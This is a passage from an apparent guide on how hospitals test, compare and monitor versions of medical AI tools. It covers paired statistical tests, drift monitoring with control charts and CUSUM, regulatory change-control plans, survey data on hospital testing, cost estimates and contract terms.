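After an update, the hospital runs both versions on the same panel. Suppose they give these results on the 200 films with a collapsed lung:

| Invented example | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 168 | 12 |
| Old version misses it | 3 | 17 |

The 185 films on which the versions agree don't show which one is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 15 disagreements. If the versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3:

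p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 15 tosses. The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the hospital had tested the two versions on different sets of 200 films and found the same totals, 180 and 171, the p-value would have been about 0.17.

The new version's sensitivity is 4.5 points lower (95% interval 0.8 to 8.2), which means about 36 more missed collapses a year. Its 171 correct answers still meet the minimum rule's pass mark of 170, so it is good enough to use, but the hospital should stay on the old version if it can.

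A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an update is safe. With six newly wrong answers and one newly right, p is 0.125, but the best estimate is 20 more missed collapses a year. The hospital could instead set a margin in advance and accept an update only if the 95% interval rules out a loss of more than five points. The update in this example would narrowly fail, because its interval extends to a loss of 5.1 points.

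The films without a collapse need their own comparison, because an update may find more cases simply by flagging more films. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* ran two versions on the X-rays of 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis. At the old threshold, the new version found 270 cases instead of 253, but specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1% and 36% more people would have needed a laboratory test. When the researchers raised the threshold until the new version also found 253 cases, its specificity was 43.2%, not significantly different from the old version's. (Both figures are low partly because radiologists had already judged most of these X-rays suspicious.)

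A new version can also lower scores. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (2022) found that version 6 of another tuberculosis product, CAD4TB, needed a threshold of 64 to match radiologists' sensitivity of 88%, while version 7 needed 58. A clinic that updated to version 7 but kept the threshold at 64 would have missed more cases, even though version 7 performed better, with a specificity of 76% at that sensitivity compared with 64% for version 6.

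Total scores can hide how many individual answers have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a breast screening tool, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The new version was clearly better on the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving its highest risk score to 58 that the old version had scored lower, and a lower score to 11 that the old version had scored highest. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the totals were almost the same (90 and 89), but the result changed for 47 women. A department should therefore compare the totals and also check whether the newly missed cases have something in common.

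Language models complicate the comparison because they can give different answers to the same question. If an assistant's verdict changes on 5% of repeated questions, about 15 of 300 answers will change even without an update. These random changes tend to cancel out, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Running each version several times and comparing the average score for each question reduces the problem.

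### Refreshing and protecting the panel

A panel goes out of date as equipment and patients change. The hospital could replace a fifth of it each year with recent films, drawn at random and labelled by the same rule, and run the current version on them so that the next comparison is still paired. It shouldn't deliberately add films that the current version got wrong, because that version scores zero on them and a new version can only match or beat it.

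The hospital should withhold the panel from the vendor, like the original test films, because a vendor that trains on everything its customers send could unintentionally tune its next version to those films. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, every retest sends the films there, so the contract should forbid the vendor to keep them or train on them. The hospital can also mix them, unmarked, among ordinary films. When it reports an error, it can illustrate the problem with a similar film from outside the panel. The panel also stops being a fair test if the hospital keeps adjusting thresholds or prompts until the tool does well on it.

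### Monitoring between retests

A hospital can't rely on the regulator to notice a slow decline in an AI tool's performance. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because gradual degradation isn't a reportable event.

The simplest local monitor is a control chart, which plots a figure such as weekly flags against fixed limits. The invented hospital takes about 769 films a week and expects the tool to flag 6.7% of them, or 51.5. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected number:

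limit = 51.5 + 3 × √(769 × 0.067 × 0.933) = 72.3

If nothing has changed, 73 or more flags will occur by chance in about one week in 500, so the hospital can expect a false alarm about once every ten years. But the chart is slow to detect small changes. If the share of healthy films that the tool flags rises from 5% to 6%, the alarm will take 26 weeks on average to go off.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small excesses from week to week:

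new total = old total + this week's flags − 55

The total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The 55 is roughly halfway between the normal number of flags and the 59 expected after the rise to 6%. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 32, false alarms are about as rare as with the control chart, but the average delay falls to eight weeks. Both methods usually detect a doubling of the false-alarm rate within two weeks. A second running total can detect a fall in flags.

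These figures hold only if chance alone makes the weekly count vary. Real counts vary more because the mix of patients also changes. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week swings at their London sites and concluded that such swings make drift hard to detect. If the real spread at the invented hospital is 30% wider than chance alone would produce, the control chart will give a false alarm every year or two instead of every ten years. The hospital should therefore set its limits from several months of its own counts.

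Flag counts are a poor measure of missed cases, so the hospital needs to monitor sensitivity separately. Each time radiologists confirm a collapse, the hospital subtracts one point from a running score if the tool flagged the film and adds six if it didn't, again never going below zero. With an alarm at 35 points, a tool that finds 90% of collapses causes a false alarm roughly every two years. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the alarm comes after about 70 collapses, which takes between four and five weeks. By then the tool will have missed about seven more patients than at 90%.

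### Late outcomes and treated patients

Some errors come to light only years later. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91% for Google's mammography AI when they counted only cancers found at that screening visit, but 54% when they followed the women for 39 months and included later cancers. Some of those later cancers may not have been visible on the original images, so the 54% may include misses that the AI could not have avoided. Sensitivity figures from different periods are comparable only if they use the same length of follow-up. Otherwise, a clinic that compared last month's figure, which has no follow-up, with an older one that does would see a large improvement that hadn't happened.

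Treatment prompted by the AI can also change the outcomes used to measure its performance. Suppose 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without any alert, and a model flags 600 of them along with 2,400 others. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 20% of its alerts are correct. If early treatment then prevents sepsis in 200 of the 600, the records will show 800 cases, 400 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls to 50% and the share of correct alerts to 13%, because the 200 prevented cases are counted as false alarms. Retraining on these records would lead the model to rate such patients as low risk.

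The error can also go the other way, as with the Epic alerts that may have prompted orders counted in the definition of sepsis. A flag can't change what is on an X-ray, but it may lead a radiologist to look harder and report a sliver of air that would have gone unnoticed on an unflagged film. This makes the tool look more sensitive than it is. The hospital can avoid this problem by having radiologists read a random sample of films without seeing the flags. For sepsis, the cleanest method would be to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify once doctors believe the alerts help. The hospital can at least keep its silent-run results as a baseline from before any alert affected treatment.

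### Recurring local validation

External validation tests a model on data from outside the site where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that this has become the de facto test before deployment and is the wrong one. Researchers often choose external data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Passing on one or a few of these data sets doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well elsewhere, or show that it is useful.

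The argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works. The letter says that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between them. Youssef and colleagues recommend that every site test a model on its own past data, run it silently, tune it if necessary, and repeat the test at intervals.

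Hellmeier and colleagues also want repeated local testing, but their framework starts with external validation, meaning that the model has passed a test on at least one outside group of patients. Three of the four researchers work for x-cardiac, a company in this field. Both kinds of testing are worth keeping, because a hospital choosing among ten products can't test them all, and regulators can't review every hospital's results. External studies can also include far more cases of rare conditions, such as tension pneumothorax, than one hospital will see in years.

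Results since 2023 support repeated testing more clearly than they support abandoning external validation. Kelly's team first tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, including 45,653 from the two services that later ran it silently. The earlier study was a good guide to how well the AI would rank women in 2023 but not to the threshold it would need, so even a test on a service's own patients had gone out of date in seven years.

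*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) followed one product in Moscow through repeated testing and monitoring, and credits this process with higher accuracy and more stable performance. There was no comparison group, so the product might have improved anyway. The missing evidence is a comparison between hospitals that retest regularly and similar hospitals that don't.

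### Change control plans and contract terms

In the US, a manufacturer can update a medical AI product without a new submission for each change if FDA has authorised a plan covering those changes. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can submit this plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects.

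The guidance, which replaced FDA's 2024 edition, isn't binding. The 2024 edition recommended that the labelling state that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the labelling should describe the change and the device's current performance. A buyer can ask for this information even if the vendor doesn't publish it.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). About three-quarters of the 43 plans specified how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, only 30% relied on writing to users directly, and 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a hospital could easily miss.

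Plans may also allow different versions at different sites. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a non-binding document from an international forum of regulators, covers changes made for a single clinic or patient, but warns that some countries may not permit them. A hospital with its own version has to measure that version's accuracy itself, as with Epic's retrained sepsis model. IMDRF also suggests advance notice of major changes that could affect a hospital's operations.

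A plan can set a demanding test. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. But an update can pass the manufacturer's test and still do worse on one hospital's films, so the invented hospital would want these terms in its contract:

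- *Notice.* The vendor gives 30 days' warning of any change that could alter an output, with its own results for both versions on the same cases.
- *Version pinning.* The hospital can stay on the version it tested for at least 90 days after the new one appears. Urgent security fixes are exempt, but the hospital reruns the panel afterwards.
- *Parallel access.* The hospital can run both versions on its panel before it switches, and return to the old one if the new one fails.
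- *Records.* Every result carries the version number that produced it.

The periods are matters of judgement, but tuberculosis programmes have already needed such terms. According to the Lunit comparison, programmes have had to investigate for themselves to learn of changes that affected accuracy, and they are unlikely to be able to run two versions side by side.

Hospitals should pin a version to gain time to test an update, not to avoid updating. In the Norwegian study, the older version gave its highest score to 47 fewer of the cancers found at screening than the newer one. Vendors also retire old versions, and companies that host language models may do so on their own schedule, so the contract should state how long the tested version will remain available. In August, FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to monitor medical devices built on generative AI after they are sold.

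## Who does the checking, what it costs and what rules require

Retests and contract terms help only if someone at the hospital has the time and authority to use them. In surveys, most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing it, but those surveys give little detail on how thorough the testing is, and interviews with people in the field are less reassuring.

### How many hospitals test

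The main source is the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. In 2023, 2,425 hospitals answered its questions about AI, and about 65% of them used predictive models. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of the answers in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of the hospitals using such models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias.

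ONC, the US government's health IT office, later compared the 2023 answers with those from 2024:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Tested accuracy of some or a few | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after introduction | Not asked | 58% |
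| Monitored some or a few | Not asked | 20% |

Nong's 61% is close to the first row, so it probably leaves out hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported testing the accuracy of at least some models and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that tested none. The survey goes to the chief executive, who passes it to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital probably has no central record of its tests. Testing was less common in other surveys. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy.

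The survey's definition of local testing is also broad. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the 2024 question covered evaluation on data from the "hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test at a sister site. A hospital could give the same answer whether it checked ten cases or a thousand.

Hospitals with more money test more. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* lists higher operating margins, health system membership and the ability to build models in-house as features of hospitals that tested for bias. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health adds that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test than those using models from outside developers. Hospitals that buy models need a local check more, because they didn't choose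 the training data and may not know what it was. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong suggests technical help modelled on the regional centres that once helped medical practices and hospitals adopt electronic records.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The testing questions above covered only predictive AI, so they don't show how many hospitals check generative AI, such as the software that now drafts their clinical notes.

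### The responsibility vacuum

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal or policy experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions that build AI themselves. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and then settled on a check "once a year at least". Such a hospital could truthfully report in the national survey that it monitors its models.

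Each group gave a reason why someone else should do the checking. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should oversee deployment, and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened by old software to do so. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. A computer scientist described a laboratory data system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

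Owens and colleagues also argue that ignorance can benefit an institution, which may escape liability for harm it never knew about. Their interviews are weaker evidence for this than for the lack of clear ownership. Participants talked mostly about the fear of being left behind, and the liability argument comes largely from earlier sociological work. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. But the incentive is real for any hospital that tests, since a patient's lawyer could request the written record of a poor result.

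In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That works if each group has a different task. The survey answer doesn't show whether they do, and groups that share a task may each assume that another has done it. Putting one named person in charge, as medical laboratories do, prevents this.

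### An estimate of the reading hours

None of these surveys shows what testing costs. The reading hours for the invented hospital can at least be estimated, from four assumptions:

- The test set has 200 films with a collapsed lung and 980 without.
- Two radiologists read every film, at one minute each, because they answer only one question.
- Each reader is wrong on 5% of films, independently, so they disagree on about 112.
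- A third radiologist spends five minutes on each disagreement.

The two readings take about 39 hours and settling the disagreements takes about nine, roughly 49 hours in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is just under $10,000. If each reading takes two minutes, the total rises to 88 hours. The estimate excludes the work of searching the reports, extracting the films, removing names and connecting the software, which could easily cost more than the reading.

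A faster design has one radiologist read every film and a second check only those the first calls positive. This takes about 24 hours, which saves 25. But it would leave some 20 real collapses labelled as healthy, and the tool would flag most of them, which would be counted as false positives. A tool with a true specificity of 95% would then appear to have 93%, right at the hospital's minimum, and the hospital could end up rejecting a good tool.

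Repeat tests soon take more time than the first one. Each six-monthly retest, on 82 new films showing a collapse and 910 other films, would take about 41 hours on the same assumptions, or 82 hours a year. Rerunning the retained panel after an update needs no new reading, because its films already have reference answers.

A small hospital has to do as much of this work as a large one. A hospital that takes 4,000 films a year sees about 80 collapsed lungs, so it would need a full year's cases, or a search of its archive, to reach 82. It would also spend as many reading hours as a hospital with ten times as many patients. This alone could explain much of the gap between large and small hospitals in the surveys.

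Local checking also takes time. Mass General Brigham's silent run of its sepsis model lasted more than five months, and the vendor may want a signature well before that.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Who tests | Best case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | A large hospital with its own data staff | Small hospitals can't afford it, and a department may go easy on a tool it asked for |
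| The vendor, on the deployer's cases | A hospital with nobody who can run the software | The vendor profits from a pass |
| A shared assurance laboratory | Many hospitals considering the same unmodified product | Its cases come from other hospitals |
| An accreditor that sends blinded cases | Hospitals that have configured the same product differently | None of the cases is local |

A vendor can run the test fairly if it never sees the answers. The hospital chooses the films, sends them without labels, receives the outputs with a version number, and scores them itself. This saves the hospital little time, since its radiologists still do all the reading. Having the vendor's own readers supply the reference answers would save the hospital the 49 hours of reading, but the check would no longer be independent.

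Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, WISeR, shows why someone other than the vendor should measure the AI's performance. The vendors use AI to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and they earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong. They became public only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

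The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, planned a network of shared laboratories. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI describes how it would certify laboratories to ISO 17025, an international standard for competence and impartiality in testing. The laboratories would measure accuracy overall and in subgroups of patients, publish the results and continue to monitor models in use. CHAI expected both vendors and hospitals to be customers, and hoped the laboratories would help rural clinics that lack the expertise to test models. It presented the laboratories as an addition to local validation, not a replacement.

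CHAI's next large programme was a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two organisations would write guidance together and develop a certification. The resulting certificate covers how hospitals manage AI, whereas the laboratories were to test the models themselves. It is unclear whether any laboratory ever received the certificate planned for them, so a hospital shouldn't count on finding a certified one. Shared testing is still a sound idea for products that many hospitals use unchanged. Ten hospitals sharing one 49-hour test would need about five hours each, and could use the time saved for a smaller check on their own films. Penn LDI lists third-party laboratories among the alternatives to the proposals modelled on CLIA.

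Blinded cases are routine in medical laboratories, where the practice is called proficiency testing. An outside body sends every laboratory the same samples without the answers, and staff must handle them like patients' samples. US rules require five samples three times a year for most of the tests they cover, and a laboratory must get at least four of the five right. Five cases would be far too few to measure an AI tool's sensitivity. On five films with a collapsed lung, a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass 63% of the time, and one at 90% would fail 8% of the time. An accreditor could send 200 films instead, because they cost little to copy.

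Even a shared set of 200 films would mostly test whether each hospital had installed the software correctly. Locked software produces the same output from the same file everywhere, so a hospital whose results differ from the rest probably has the wrong version, the wrong threshold or a fault in its image feed, all of which are useful to find. The test would be more informative for systems that each buyer sets up differently, such as a retrained sepsis model or an assistant with a local prompt. The accreditor would need new cases for every round, because vendors could get the old ones from their customers.

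The invented hospital is large enough to do its own testing. A hospital a tenth of its size would do better to choose a product using published or shared results, then test it on about 50 of its own archived collapses to rule out a gross failure.

### Binding duties and advice

| Measure | Who has to follow it | What it asks about local accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US certification of health-record software | Developers that want the certificate | Nothing from hospitals; the developers' duty to disclose performance ends on December 28, 2026 |
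| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Nobody; hospitals may volunteer | Policies for local validation and monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Monitoring in use, but no set accuracy test |
| US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance | Nobody directly; examiners used it in reviewing banks | Validation of the bank's own use of a vendor's model |

None of the four would legally oblige the invented hospital to test its tool on its own films before switching it on.

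A 2023 rule set what HHS (2023), the US health department, called the first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health-record software, which more than 96% of hospitals use. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and measured performance. The HTI-5 rule, made final in October 2026, removes this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The final rule is otherwise milder than the draft. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule drops 14.

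According to Nonalgorithmic, the government justified the removal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety belongs to FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. For local verification, their argument is the stronger one, because testers need the information even if doctors never look at it. Many tools inside record systems also fall outside FDA's device review.

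The Joint Commission and CHAI issued guidance in 2025 that calls for policies on local validation, monitoring and use, according to 24x7. The lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is explicitly non-binding. The certification followed in June 2026. Its five areas are monitoring and validation of safety performance, governance, data management, bias reduction and training (HIT Consultant, 2026). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification.

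Tonoc Bonilla (2026), a health-care lawyer, explains that the certificate doesn't cover any particular AI product. A vendor can't use a customer's certificate as evidence that its tool is accurate, and a certified hospital still has to test what it buys. The programme could become more important if the Joint Commission made it part of ordinary accreditation, which few hospitals could do without.

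The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. Any deployer that suspects a serious risk must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which gives European buyers a written claim to test. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025, so deployers have to check which date and scope apply to their system.

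The fullest official description of buyer testing comes from banking. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models that banks build or buy, for example to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Banks were to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had built and tested the product, check the model against their own outcomes, record any local adjustments, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing how the outputs responded to changes in the inputs and on comparing the results with those of other models. A bank has to work from its supervisor's current guidance, but a hospital could adopt the 2011 approach almost unchanged.

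### Terms to agree before signing

With the federal disclosure duty about to end, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. A hospital also needs the right to run a test and to act on the result. It has most bargaining power before it signs, so the invented hospital would ask for these terms then:

- *Trial access.* Three months' use of the exact version on offer, without a commitment to buy. This allows an archive test and a few weeks' silent run. The hospital needs the raw scores as well as the flags, or it can't check the threshold.
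- *Data.* The ban on keeping the hospital's films or training on them applies during the trial too, and the hospital owns the outputs. In the US, a vendor that handles identifiable films also needs a privacy agreement with the hospital under HIPAA, the health privacy law.
- *Publication.* The hospital may publish its results with the product's name and version. The vendor gets 30 days to comment but has no veto.
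- *Remedies.* The contract states the pass marks and what follows from each result.

Vendors will probably resist the publication term most, and some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. Without that term, every hospital has to discover the same fault for itself. For example, hospitals that read the Stockholm comparison of brain-bleed tools still can't tell whether they are using one of the two weaker products.

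The two acceptance rules translate directly into remedies. On 200 films with a collapsed lung, the contract could say:

| Collapses found (invented example) | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 173 or more | Fits the claim of 90% and beats the minimum of 80% | The purchase goes ahead at full price |
| 170 to 172 | Good enough to use, but below the claim | The hospital may buy at a reduced price |
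| 169 or fewer | Not shown to beat the minimum | The hospital may leave without paying |

Specificity would need its own marks. A tool that truly finds 90% of collapses would miss the mark for full price about 4% of the time by chance, so a vendor could fairly ask for one repeat on new films. The hospital can agree if the contract sets the stricter marks for two attempts in advance and the vendor pays for reading the extra films.
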